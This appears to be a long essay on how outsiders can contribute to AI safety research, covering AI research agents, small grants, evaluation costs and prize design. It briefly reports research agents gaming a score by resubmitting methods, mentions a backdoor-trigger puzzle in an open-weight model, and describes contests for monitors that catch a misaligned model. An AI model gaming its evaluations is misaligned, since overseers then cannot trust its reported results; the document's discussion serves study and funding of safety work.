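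Some evidence suggests that research on small public models can carry over to larger ones. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents to devise training methods that reduce faults such as deception and flattery in open-weight models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. The methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, although the biggest commercial models are presumably much larger than that.

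The same team also had an AI agent create training data for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated safety audit, compared with 72% for the released model. Chen was on a fellowship at Anthropic and Kirchner works there. An outsider could in principle rent the hardware for the team's experiments on small models, but could not have repeated this one, because outsiders have no way to obtain an unfinished version of a commercial model.

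Secrecy also matters much less for some topics than for others. Wentworth can develop his theory of agency without knowing a company's latest training recipe, which a researcher would need to study how it produces deceptive models. An outsider's idea that is easy to copy, as the logit lens was, can spread without any company agreeing to adopt it.

One proposal would let outside researchers read companies' private work after signing a non-disclosure agreement, without becoming employees. But few academics and doctoral students would want to join, because they need to publish, and every extra reader adds some risk of a leak. Someone who suggested a version of the idea found that it solved no problem that any of the researchers they contacted had. This suggests that secrecy is a smaller practical obstacle than the general argument implies, at least for those researchers. They probably didn't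 include people who had given up on outside research because of secrecy.

### AI agents as assistants and competitors

By 2026, AI agents could do much of the engineering that part-time researchers used to do on weekends. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two NeurIPS submissions that were not yet public, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when the data given to a model have changed. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model credits and separate computing credits to produce a paper. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as if reviewing for a conference.

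The agents searched the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. Nine of the 11 project collaborators who made a prediction beforehand had expected them to get stuck in a loop of errors. The papers were still bad enough to be clear rejections. On a scale from 1 to 6, the one on personas scored 2 and the other scored 1.

The agents mostly failed through poor judgment. They started with reasonable hypotheses, similar to the original authors', then dropped them after weak tests on small datasets. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. Both agents finished with more than half of their model credits unspent. When AI reviewing tools criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of rethinking the research.

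Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading, and they may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and saw nearly all the same failures. They plan further runs with newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5, and the result may not hold for long.

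For now, the work by Kirgis and colleagues suggests that someone with a job could sensibly divide research with an AI agent. An agent that runs for six days works 144 hours, about as many as a person working five hours a week does in 29 weeks. The person could spend their five hours on what the agents did badly, such as deciding whether a hypothesis has had a fair test. A well-paid engineer or a small grant could cover a run, which costs less than $1,500 in model credits, plus computing. But the study did not test an agent directed by a part-timer, and newcomers often lack good research judgment more than anything else.

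Chen and colleagues offer a less comfortable comparison. Their agents worked in teams of five, each team trying to fix one fault in a small model. They tried a method, looked at its score and tried again for up to 48 hours. For each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

c = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, (c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ)^(1/n), and was zero if any one test showed no improvement. A method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities was disqualified.

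As a human baseline, they paid 28 researchers $150 an hour to propose methods for seven of the faults. The researchers had worked on technical AI safety for two and a half years on average, and each could spend up to eight hours per idea. The agents' best method beat the best human method on all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, so running five for that long would cost roughly $130, excluding computing costs. A researcher who spent the full eight hours on an idea would cost $1,200.

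Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, for good reasons. The humans submitted an idea and never saw how it scored, whereas the agents could learn from each failure. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. On three of the seven faults, every human idea either scored zero or failed the check on general abilities, and a second attempt might have fixed some of those. The experiment shows that agents can search through methods far more cheaply than people, but not that they have better ideas.

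In the same experiment, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from an experienced person's proposal and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two sets did about equally well, which is worrying for anyone hoping to contribute ideas. Human ideas still helped indirectly, because all the agents had first read the same published research.

If these results hold up, the small experiments that suit part-timers best are the easiest to automate, as long as the fault already has a good test. Chen and colleagues suggest that people could choose or build the tests, let agents do the searching, and then refine what the agents find. Building a test for a fault that nobody has measured yet looks like a good part-time project, since it needs careful thought and examples more than computing power. Somebody also has to check the agents' work, because Chen and colleagues caught cheating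 in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance.

Much theoretical work has no test of this kind. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that parts of alignment research are hard for people to supervise, so automated research could look convincing but contain serious errors that neither humans nor other agents notice. Outsiders who can find such errors would become more valuable as agents produce more research, but they would also have to search through more papers, including many that people had an agent write over a weekend and never checked properly.

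## Small grants to individuals

Funders make small grants to individuals for computing time and living expenses. Renting computing time for one experiment can cost less than $2,000, while living for six months without a job costs many times that. Some funders provide office space or computing credits instead of cash.

### From application to report

BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, has one of the quickest schemes. According to BlueDot's *Rapid Grants*, an applicant submits a plan and a budget for up to $20,000 on a form that takes about 15 minutes. BlueDot looks for a worthwhile direction, evidence that the applicant can make progress and a clear use for the money. It decides in about five days on average and, after some checks, pays the full amount in one payment. The recipient must get written approval for any major change of plan and send a short report within 60 days of finishing.

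BlueDot has awarded 1,359 of these grants, totaling $4.3 million and averaging about $3,200. The number of grants exceeds the 1,100 FTEs McAleese counted in the whole field in 2025, but some people have presumably received several, and an unknown share of the money went to biosecurity, meetups and travel. BlueDot can't send money to some countries, including India and China, which excludes many potential researchers.

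The scheme started smaller. *We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants*, an earlier BlueDot announcement, raised the limit to $10,000 and mentioned that requests above $5,000 might involve a phone call. At that stage BlueDot wanted applicants to have work under way and a specific cost holding it up. It now also pays for time to explore a new direction. This helps people who have an idea but no results yet, although it is harder to tell afterwards whether the money was well spent.

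### Salaries, regranting and larger awards

The Long-Term Future Fund, which is now closing, often paid people's living costs for months at a time. *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) reports that the fund paid $5.36 million in 141 grants over those 11 months, an average of about $38,000. One researcher, Logan Smith, had received $40,000 every six months for two years. At that rate, the average Rapid Grant would last about two weeks, so it is more useful to people who already have an income. BlueDot's *Grants* lists a separate scheme, with a 45-minute form, for people who want to work full time on AI safety or biosecurity. The scheme's 84 grants average about $63,000.

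The Long-Term Future Fund accepted 159 of 825 applications (19.3%) in the 11 months that Zhang and colleagues cover. It had accepted 37.4% between January 2022 and April 2023, according to Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023). The rate fell partly because the fund raised its standards at the end of 2022, when there was less money for this kind of work, and again several times in 2023 as its own cash ran short. Someone it rejected in September 2023 might therefore have won a grant with the same application 18 months earlier.

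For most applications to the Long-Term Future Fund, one part-time manager made the assessment and the chair checked it, according to the outgoing chair (Bergal 2023, *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*). If managers disagreed, they could vote. They leaned towards funding a project when one of them was very excited and the others were neutral, because they expected a few big successes to provide most of the value. A project that everybody mildly liked seemed less likely to be a big success.

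Regranting depends even more on one person's enthusiasm. A donor gives budgets to chosen individuals, called regrantors, who each decide where to spend the money. On the funding platform Manifund, 22 regrantors have made 331 grants worth $5.1 million, according to its *Where regrantors give*. Regrantors can look for recipients instead of waiting for applications. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, for example, asked the research group Forethought to apply and then gave it $200,000.

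Regranting can get small sums to individuals quickly. In the funding cycle from spring 2025 to mid-2026, Manifund's regrantors made 146 grants totalling about $2 million. About half were for $5,000 or less, including $900 for a student to present a paper at NeurIPS. But more than half of the money went to eight projects, all of them organisations, teams or programmes.

The Alignment Project's awards are much larger, from £50,000 to £1 million (Cummings, 2026, *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects*), and its selection is slower to match. The project opened in July 2025 and had announced its awards by early March 2026. The UK AI Security Institute assessed every proposal for relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and the team's ability. It then helped shortlisted applicants improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a moderation board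 assessed the full proposals.

| Scheme | Average grant | Applications accepted | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid Grants | $3,200 | unknown | BlueDot |
| Long-Term Future Fund, 2023–24 | $38,000 | 19% | usually one manager and the chair |
| Manifund regranting, 2025–26 | $14,000 | unknown | one regrantor |
| Alignment Project | £450,000 | under 8% | expert reviewers and a board |

### Offices, computing and credits

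For some projects, computing is the only significant cost. The Long-Term Future Fund gave Joshua Clymer $1,500 to rent processors for his first technical AI safety project. He wanted to find out whether a model trained to follow instructions on easy tasks would also follow them on hard ones, where the people training it can't check the answers. He and his co-authors published a paper and a benchmark. They found that the models often failed to follow instructions on the hard tasks, even when they very probably had the knowledge to answer correctly.

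BlueDot offers participants in its technical project course small grants for similar costs, such as rented processors and access to commercial models. It covers only costs it has confirmed in writing for the participant's project.

Thinking Machines Lab offers credits of up to $50,000 and lists experiments it would like to support with them. In one, researchers would train a model to be better at defending computer systems, then measure how much better it had also become at attacking them. Others would test whether a model's safeguards survive further training by someone trying to remove them, or whether removing dangerous material from training data makes a model less dangerous. A part-time researcher could take on a small piece of one of these large questions.

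Giving credits to a stranger is less risky for the funder than giving cash, because the recipient can't spend them on rent or disappear with them. Credits also probably cost the company less than their face value.

Grants tied to office space are harder to combine with another job. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* offers desks in San Francisco and Berlin, computing power, and grants that typically range from $30,000 to $100,000. The institute strongly favours people who will work at one of the offices, regularly or for concentrated periods, and considers requests for money alone only in exceptional cases. Its argument that much of the benefit comes from working alongside other researchers seems plausible, but an engineer with a full-time job in another city would have trouble taking part.

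### What it costs to judge an application

A funder has to read the applications it rejects as well as the ones it accepts. Suppose evaluators spend *h* hours on each application, their time is worth *w* dollars an hour, and they accept a share *a* of the applications. The cost of judging for each grant awarded is then

C = h × w / a

If a funder accepts 20% of applications, close to the Long-Term Future Fund's rate in 2023–24, it has to judge five for every grant it makes. The assumed value of an hour is $150, the rate Chen and colleagues paid their safety researchers.

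| Hours per application | Cost per grant awarded | Share of a $3,000 grant | Share of a $50,000 grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | $188 | 6% | 0.4% |
| 1 | $750 | 25% | 1.5% |
| 5 | $3,750 | 125% | 7.5% |

A manager of the Long-Term Future Fund estimated that evaluating a stranger's application takes at least five extra hours, and often ten, for interviews, references and a closer look at the plan. The manager expected that without this work the average grant would do more harm than good. If that is right, vetting a stranger properly costs too much to justify a $3,000 grant.

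Screening applications first makes evaluation cheaper. If evaluators spend 15 minutes on each of 100 applications and another five hours on each of the best 40, they work 225 hours. At $150 an hour, that costs $33,750, or about $1,700 for each of the 20 grants they make. This is about 3% of a $50,000 grant but more than half of a $3,000 one.

A higher acceptance rate does more to lower the review cost per grant. A funder that took 15 minutes to review each application and accepted half of them would spend $75 on review for each grant it made, about 2% of the average Rapid Grant. BlueDot may also save time by favouring people from its own courses, since it already knows something about them.

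Applicants' time also has a cost, which funders rarely pay. Under Open Philanthropy's *Grant investigation policy*, however, some teams will recommend paying rejected applicants up to $2,500 for the first two to ten hours spent on a demanding application, and up to $250 an hour after that. At $250 an hour, five people who each spend 15 minutes on a form use about $310 of their own time, more than the $188 it costs to judge all five forms for 15 minutes each.

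The Long-Term Future Fund's workload suggests that the cost of evaluating applications is moderate. Bergal reports that the fund received 878 applications between March 2022 and March 2023 and funded 263 of them, for about $9.1 million. Managers generally worked three to ten hours a week. If eight managers averaged six hours a week over 50 weeks, they worked 2,400 hours, or a little under three hours per application. At $150 an hour, their time would cost about $1,400 per grant awarded, or 4% of the average grant of $35,000. The number of managers and their average hours are assumptions, but doubling the total hours would raise the share only to 8%.

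So the fund could afford to have these larger grants judged, but it struggled to find people to do it. It relied on people who spent most of their time on research or other work in the field because it wanted their judgment, but they usually preferred to concentrate on their main jobs. Bergal says it had particular trouble hiring managers with expertise in technical alignment. An hour of their time may therefore be worth much more than $150 if they would otherwise spend it on good research.

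Some funders limit who can apply. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does AI safety research, has a $12 million grant from Open Philanthropy to give to academics and independent researchers. According to FAR.AI's *Grantmaking*, it has limited time for evaluation, so it considers only researchers nominated by established experts, though it plans to open public calls for proposals. The four projects it lists are all led by researchers at universities. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) describes the same constraint in an open programme that is not limited to AI. The programme funded 42 of 654 applications and turned down some good ideas because it couldn't evaluate them in enough depth.

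*Closing the LTFF* (2026), by one of the fund's outgoing managers, disputes that evaluators' hours are the biggest obstacle to spending billions of dollars well. The manager thinks it matters more that people in the field notice important ideas others have underrated. But the manager also says that small grants benefit greatly from full-time staff, so the disagreement is narrower for grants to individuals. These grants also required legal work, and the manager says they were among those that took a disproportionate amount of time and exposed the fund's parent organisation to the most risk.

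*Lightcone Commons* (2026) describes a new funding platform that pays evaluators 2% of any grant made on their recommendation, plus 3% to the platform. An evaluator who read five applications to find one $3,000 grant would earn $60, or $12 per application, which covers about five minutes' work at $150 an hour. For a $50,000 grant, the fee would be $200 per application, enough for 80 minutes. The platform's founder says that many of the most effective grants are small, but the fee gives evaluators a reason to spend their time on large ones. Evaluators also don't have to look at every application, so a small request from someone they have never heard of could easily go unread.

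### What happened after the grants

*2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021) appears to be the most systematic public follow-up of the Long-Term Future Fund's grantees. Sempere looked at grants from the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds, at least two years after the fund made them. For each, he briefly searched Google and two forums, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and judged how the project had gone compared with what he would have expected. He left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest.

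| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Forty-eight percent of the grants did at least as well as expected, and they received 41% of the money, though Sempere describes the success rate as 30 to 40%. If every grant with too little information to judge had gone well, 74% would have succeeded. Some of them may have, because when Sempere followed up on several grantees, he found work that they had not published or had put somewhere hard to find.

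He found the success rate disappointing at first, but thought it might be about right for a fund that takes risks in the hope of a few big successes. The results can't show whether it was, because his categories compare each project with expectations and don't estimate its value. Such a fund could do very well with a 40% success rate if one of the successes were extremely valuable, or badly if none were.

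Some of the grants were not for research. Sempere published two of his assessments, both of grants for work other than research. One covered $39,000 for Robert Miles to make videos about AI alignment. Average views per video rose from about 20,000 to 107,000, and Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected. The other covered a grant to a community centre in Moscow. He kept the remaining assessments private, partly because a public verdict based on a quick search could unfairly harm someone. As a result, nobody else can check how the research grants did as a group.

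Sempere also noticed that grantees who had already done the kind of work they proposed seemed to do much better. This is weak evidence for letting people prove themselves unpaid before giving them a grant, because there were only 23 grants and a single judge, who could see the applicants' past work while grading them. He also did not compare grantees with rejected applicants, so experienced people might have done just as well without the money.

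In one example from the fund's own reports, Smith received $160,000 over two years to work on sparse autoencoders, a method for breaking down a model's internal activity into parts that people can often interpret. Zhang thought that this work, together with similar research at Anthropic, was among the most meaningful progress in AI safety in 2023. A senior figure in the field strongly disagreed, and argued that only Anthropic's version had provided enough evidence to justify building on it. Zhang lacked the technical expertise to judge who was right.

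Another $40,000 paid for help turning blog posts about steering language models into academic papers. The team produced two preprints, but as far as Zhang knew, neither had appeared in a journal or at a conference by the time of the report. The research already existed, so the grant should get credit only for any extra attention or criticism the papers attracted.

Funders tend to describe their more interesting grants, and Zhang warned that the highlighted grants were probably not representative of the average one. Thirteen of the 141 grantees asked for no public report. Bergal had stopped requiring detailed reports on every grant because managers were too busy with applications. She thought making more good grants was worth the loss of information, but accepted that others could reasonably disagree.

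The reports include the dispute over Smith's work and a complaint about how few videos Miles had recently made, which makes the individual stories more believable but doesn't help to estimate the average result of a grant. The fund's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, plans to publish quarterly figures on all its grants and their assessed impact, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026). Even a short entry for every grant, including those that produced nothing, would be more informative than a few long accounts of successes.

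### Insecure income

People who live on small grants have to apply repeatedly, since two years of work on six-month stipends takes four grants. The Long-Term Future Fund's median response time was 29 days from January 2022 to April 2023. Bergal put the mean over the fund's whole history at 54 days, almost a third of the length of a six-month grant. The mean was higher because a few applicants waited much longer. One applicant complained on a forum that two emails over four months had gone unanswered.

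The rules also change. In early 2025 the Long-Term Future Fund returned to fixed rounds after accepting applications at any time. *Announcing the Q1 2025 Long-Term Future Fund grant round* gave a deadline of 15 February, with answers promised by 31 March and most grants expected to be paid by 30 April. After a pause in grantmaking, EA Funds' *Evaluation Process Update* said that charities would come first and that individuals should allow extra time. The fund then closed, and an independent researcher who depended on it would have had good reason to look for a job.

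Its replacements could make things better. The Transformative AI Fund has a full-time head and accepts applications from individuals at any time. It prioritises fast, reliable answers but has not yet committed to a response time. It is starting with only about $1 million, enough for 26 grants of the Long-Term Future Fund's average size, and is particularly interested in people who want to start organisations. Lightcone Commons expects its funders to give $15–25 million in the first round, with recommendations due by 22 October 2026. It plans a round every three months and lets some grantors pay urgent applicants immediately and be reimbursed if the next round approves the grant.

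Most part-time contributors can cope better with these delays because they have another income. A salaried engineer who waits two months for $1,500 of computing time loses some weekends of research time, while a full-time independent researcher who waits that long for living expenses may have to give up the work. Quick grants of a few thousand dollars are therefore a reasonable way to support part-time contributors, but they do little for full-time researchers who need living expenses.

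### Favouring people the funder knows

BlueDot says that members of its community are more likely to get a Rapid Grant. FAR.AI requires a nomination, and regrantors can give money to people they already work with. When Lauren Mangla gave $50,000 through Manifund to Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, she disclosed that her employer was working with it. In a comment on Bergal's post, a former manager of the Long-Term Future Fund said they had become sceptical of a system that moved money mainly within existing social circles with relatively little supervision. They thought full-time managers recruited from a wider group would help.

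Funders can reasonably defend favouring known researchers. Applicants have an incentive to exaggerate, and someone who has worked with them can often tell in a few minutes what a stranger would need five hours to find out. ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process* also lists past work among its criteria, and Sempere's review gives a little support to using it. If a funder has only 15 minutes per application, giving strangers the same chance as known researchers would probably mean paying for more bad projects.

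But this defence is much stronger for a single grant than for a funder's grants as a whole. The outsiders Oblinger had in mind are, almost by definition, people funders don't know. If every funder saves time by relying on acquaintances, none of them will learn whether the outsiders are any good. A funder could find out by setting aside, say, a tenth of its money for applicants with no connection to it, giving them small first grants, and publishing how they did compared with everyone else. A hundred grants of $3,000 would cost $300,000, plus about $19,000 to judge the applications, assuming 15 minutes for each and a 20% acceptance rate. Some of the money would be wasted, but the funder would know much more about the people it had been turning away.

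## Why a prize might buy more work per dollar

A funder that can't tell which strangers are worth backing can let them do the work first and pay for the best of it. Oscar Delaney (OscarD on the Effective Altruism Forum) argues in *AI safety prizes* (2026) that the funder then doesn't have to guess who will succeed. Applicants often know things about their own ability that they can't credibly show on a form. The funder also doesn't need to estimate the cost of the research, according to Challenge Works (2026), an organisation that designs and runs prizes.

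If a prize has a stated test, the funder pays only for results. In 1877, the Royal Agricultural Society of England offered a gold medal for a machine that could bind harvested corn into sheaves. The judges tried the entries in a field, decided that none worked well enough and did not award the medal. A year later, they gave it to an improved version of one of the same machines (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*, 2011). A funder that promises money to the best entry has to pay even if all the entries are bad.

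### How much effort a prize attracts

Economists have a standard model of contests. Suppose *n* people compete for a prize of *V* dollars, and each person's chance of winning is their share of everyone's total effort. Effort is measured by what it costs the entrant. Someone who puts in *x* while the others put in *y* between them can expect to gain

V × x / (x + y) − x

It pays to keep adding effort until one more dollar of it raises the expected winnings by exactly a dollar, which happens when V × y / (x + y)² = 1. If the entrants are identical, y is (n − 1)x, and so

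x = V(n − 1) / n²

Together they spend V(n − 1)/n. For a prize of $100,000 with 50 entrants, that is $1,960 each and $98,000 in all.

| Entrants | Effort each | Total effort | Expected profit each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $25,000 | $50,000 | $25,000 |
| 10 | $9,000 | $90,000 | $1,000 |
| 50 | $1,960 | $98,000 | $40 |
| 200 | $498 | $99,500 | $2.50 |

However many people enter, their total effort stays below the value of the prize, so money alone does not multiply effort.

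The amounts in the last column of the table affect how many people enter. Corchón's *The theory of contests* assumes that people can either enter the contest or earn a profit of ρ dollars from another activity. People enter until the two options are equally attractive, which happens at n = √(V/ρ) entrants. Fifty people would enter only if their next best option was worth $40 to them. If it was worth $1,000, ten would enter and total effort would be $90,000.

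Bad judging also reduces effort, because people have less reason to work if they expect the judges' choice to depend heavily on luck. In a more general version of the model, a person's chance of winning depends on their effort raised to a power ε. If ε is 1, the result is the same as above, and if ε is 0, effort makes no difference to who wins. Total effort is εV(n − 1)/n, which comes to $49,000 for ε = ½ and 50 entrants.

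### Getting more work than the money explains

People may value an hour of their spare time at less than an employer pays for an hour of salaried work. If the 50 entrants value their time at $40 an hour, $98,000 of effort is 2,450 hours, or 49 hours each. The same $100,000 would buy 1,000 hours from a salaried researcher who costs $100 an hour.

Small grants could buy the same cheap hours as a prize. At $40 an hour, $100,000 would pay for 2,500 of them. The saving comes from the contributors' low rates, and a prize helps only because the funder doesn't have to find and vet those people beforehand.

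The comparison also assumes that everyone is equally productive per hour. If a salaried researcher gets two and a half times as much done in an hour, 2,450 spare hours are worth 980 salaried ones and the advantage disappears. Productivity also affects who enters. Under Corchón's formulas, if two equally productive people compete, one whose time is worth $40 an hour works about 510 hours and wins 71% of the time, while one whose time is worth $100 an hour works 204 hours. If two or more people at the $40 rate enter, the person at the $100 rate does best to stay out. A cash prize may therefore attract mostly people whose time is worth less per hour, which is good for the funder only if they are also capable.

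Reputation and interest in the problem can bring in work that the prize money doesn't pay for. TopCoder, a platform for programming competitions, offered cash in only about a third of its algorithm contests. *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) reports that TopCoder's executives saw little difference in performance between contests with and without cash. The top competitors cared a great deal about coming first.

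The best-known example of extra effort is the $10 million Ansari X Prize for private spaceflight, for which 26 teams together spent over $100 million. Challenge Works cites a similar ten-to-one ratio for a lunar lander competition and attributes it to the customers and investors a win can attract. AI safety researchers usually have nothing to sell, although a prize may help them get a job or a grant. The ratio is therefore a poor guide to how much effort they would make. The $100 million also includes anything the X Prize teams would have spent without the prize.

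People may also enter because they overestimate their chances. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris (2025), in *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests*, study a version of the standard model in which entrants exaggerate how much their effort improves their odds. This overconfidence leads more people to enter. If it is small relative to the number of entrants, increasing it also makes them work harder, and their total spending can exceed the prize. If it is large, increasing it makes them work less, presumably because they think they have nearly won. *Evolutionary equilibrium in contests* cites several laboratory experiments in which players together spent more than the prize was worth.

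A funder that gets extra work in this way is benefiting from other people's mistakes. It could at least announce how many people entered the last round, though fewer people would probably enter the next one if they knew the odds.

### Costs that the prize money leaves out

Some of the 2,450 hours would duplicate other entrants' work. If each of the 50 entrants spent 15 hours reading the same background material, that would use 750 hours, nearly a third of the total. A single researcher with a grant would read it once. Several entrants might also try the same idea, especially if they keep their progress secret from rivals. Delaney suggests smaller prizes for partial results, or even for promising failures, on condition that the winners share what they found.

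Most of the financial risk falls on the entrants. In the example, 49 people give up time worth $1,960 and receive nothing. Someone who entered 50 such contests, with a one in 50 chance each time, would have a 36% chance of never winning. An engineer with a good salary can absorb the loss, but a person between jobs can't rely on a 2% chance of $100,000 to pay rent, and so might be unable to enter even with the better idea. A funder could give promising entrants a small grant first and keep a smaller prize for the end, but it would then have to choose among strangers again.

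Judging can also be expensive. The Open Philanthropy essay contest drew 135 entries. If judges spent three hours on each at $100 an hour, reading them all would cost $40,500, or 18% of the $225,000 that the contest paid out. A full essay takes longer to read than a short grant application. The report *Rising to the challenge* also notes that the costs of designing and managing a prize are likely to arise before anyone wins it.

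Testing entries was also expensive for the agricultural society. In 1878, someone estimated that its machinery trials cost £2,000 a year, when it offered roughly five to ten awards annually. If those awards averaged £50, about the mean for its money prizes, the trials cost at least four times as much as the awards. The expense was a major reason the society later held fewer competitions.

### When only the best entry matters

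A funder who wants one good solution may care more about the best entry than about the total amount of work. Suppose experts would score part-time contributors' entries at 50 out of 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 10 and a roughly bell-shaped distribution. The best of five entries would score about 62 on average, and the best of 50 about 72. If a typical salaried researcher would score 65, the funder would do better with the 50 entrants. More entrants help most when their scores vary widely. With a standard deviation of 5, the best of 50 would score only about 61, and it would be better to hire the researcher.

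Boudreau and colleagues studied 9,661 TopCoder contests held from 2001 to 2007. TopCoder divided competitors into separate rooms to work on the same problem, and the number in each room varied for reasons such as people signing up but not appearing. The average score was about 283 points, and each additional competitor lowered it by about five points. The winning score generally fell by less. But more competitors raised the winning score on problems that combined several areas of knowledge, where it was harder to know which approach would work.

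This is good evidence because the researchers compared rooms working on the same problem and controlled for the competitors' skill. But nearly all the rooms had between 15 and 20 people, so the result may not hold for a contest with 200. *Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers* also shows mathematically that some experts may work harder as a contest grows, because they expect to need a better entry to win.

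The funder also has to recognise the best entry. TopCoder scored programs with automated tests, but no such test exists for most conceptual research. If judges' scores have a correlation *r* with the true quality of the entries, the entry they rank first has an average quality of

m + r × s × e

where *m* is the average quality, *s* is the standard deviation, and *e* is how many standard deviations the best of *n* entries typically lies above the average. For 50 entries, *e* is about 2.25. With perfect judges, the winner in the example has a quality of 72. With *r* = 0.5, it has a quality of 61, which is worse than the salaried researcher's 65. Half of the benefit of having many entrants has gone, and the funder still has to pay for reading all their work.

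### A century of farm machinery

The agricultural society's prizes provide some of the best historical data on whether prizes increase innovation. Brunt and colleagues collected 15,032 entries to its competitions from 1839 to 1939 and matched them with British patents. For each category of machinery, they compared years with different prizes.

Doubling the total prize money was associated with 7% more entrants, and offering one more medal with 12% more. Doubling the number of money prizes while keeping their average value the same was associated with 23% more entrants, but larger prizes did not attract more people. Manufacturers said that even winning didn't repay their costs, but they could advertise the award to farmers.

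The evidence that prizes led to more inventions is weaker. Over the whole century, Brunt and colleagues found no statistically significant effect on the number of patents. They did find one for 1856 to 1872, when the society rotated its prizes among types of machinery on a fixed three-year schedule. In those years an extra medal was associated with 8% more patents, and a doubling of prize money with less than 1% more. They consider the results from this period more reliable because the society couldn't target fields that were already busy. But some inventors may have delayed a patent to fit the schedule.

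The prizes might also have drawn inventors away from other machines. Between 1856 and 1872, 454 people entered at least twice, and 95 of them switched to a different category. Brunt and colleagues found no sign that a prize made people more likely to switch, and concluded in 2011 that redirected work couldn't explain the increase in patents. In the abstract of the published version, Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2012), *Inducement prizes and innovation*, they allowed that redirection explains part of it. Similarly, an AI safety prize that mainly attracted people already paid to do safety research would add much less new work than one might expect from its entry list.

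The evidence from another set of historical prizes is less favourable. *Prestige and Profit*, a study of several thousand prizes offered by the Royal Society of Arts, finds that people with commercially valuable inventions usually patented them and ignored the prizes. This was partly because the society at first refused to reward patented inventions. Similarly, a capable researcher today might ignore a $20,000 contest because an AI company is offering them a job.

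There is little evidence on modern prizes. *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation*, a review by Rethink Priorities for Open Philanthropy, found relatively little published research on large prizes with criteria set in advance. In the discussion of the review, one of its authors could imagine money mattering more in small, unglamorous prizes but did not know how best to design them. Even Challenge Works, which has an interest in promoting prizes, acknowledges that only a few studies have convincingly tested whether the innovation would have happened without the prize. There is little reason to expect the 7% or 12% effect on Victorian machine makers to hold for people who write about alignment in their evenings.

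### Paying later

A prize also lets the funder keep its money invested while people work. Delaney thinks high investment returns could make paying later more than twice as good as paying now. At 26% a year, for example, $50,000 grows to about $100,000 in three years, so a funder could promise a $100,000 prize and set aside only half today.

A commenter on Delaney's post points out a flaw in this argument. If entrants can earn the same return as the funder, a prize of $100,000 in three years is worth only $50,000 to them now, and it should attract less effort to match. The funder gains only by expecting a higher return than the entrants do. If entrants would otherwise earn 4% in a savings account, the prize is worth about $89,000 to them now, which still leaves the funder a large gain. But people who need money for rent may discount a payment three years away much more heavily.

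The funder also has to stay in operation until the prize is due, and the Future Fund did not. Delaney recommends putting prize money somewhere with a very low risk of bankruptcy. If a funder's investments lost value, it would still owe the full prize.

Delaney hopes that advanced AI systems will later do much of the judging, which would save experts' time. Waiting would also let judges see which ideas proved useful. Another commenter proposed judging each year's work once a year for the following ten years and awarding $10 million each time. Doing this for ten years of work would cost $1 billion and take 20 years. It would reward work that looked unimportant at first, but someone with a promising idea today would have to guess what ten future juries will value.

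### Which safety problems suit a prize

Delaney argues that prizes work best when nobody can predict the winner and a correct solution is easy to check. If there is an obvious person to do the work, the funder should pay that person directly. According to Challenge Works' summary of economist Brian Wright's framework, grants and contracts also suit predictable work that is likely to succeed.

Delaney thinks the most promising subject is hardware for verifying how companies and governments use their AI chips. One proposal is to modify data centres so they can run finished AI models but can't train new ones. A funder could offer a prize for a working prototype that meets limits on cost and performance, or promise to buy a fixed number of devices from whoever makes them. Checking a device would be easier than judging an essay, but probably still expensive, since the judges would have to try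 to defeat it as a hostile owner would. Few part-time contributors could build one, but they might do better with a related problem such as zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a fact about a computation without revealing the data involved.

Interpretability puzzles fit part-time contributors much better. The trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offered about $50,000 for finding the trigger of a hidden behavior that Jane Street had planted in an open-weight model. Anyone could download the model, and the organisers could check a solution quickly because they already knew the answer. But a method for finding planted triggers might fail on problems that arise by accident in training. Delaney also warns that interpretability changes direction quickly, citing the decline of sparse autoencoders. A prize for improving one method could be out of date before anyone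 wins it.

Contests in AI control, which tries to limit the harm a model can do even if it is misaligned, would fall somewhere in between. Entrants could use a weak model to build a monitor that has to catch a stronger model's harmful actions with a fixed amount of computing power. Judges could score the monitors automatically, but entrants might then tune them to the test. According to Challenge Works, economists who model large prizes similarly argue that people competing for cash have little reason to work on qualities that the rules don't measure.

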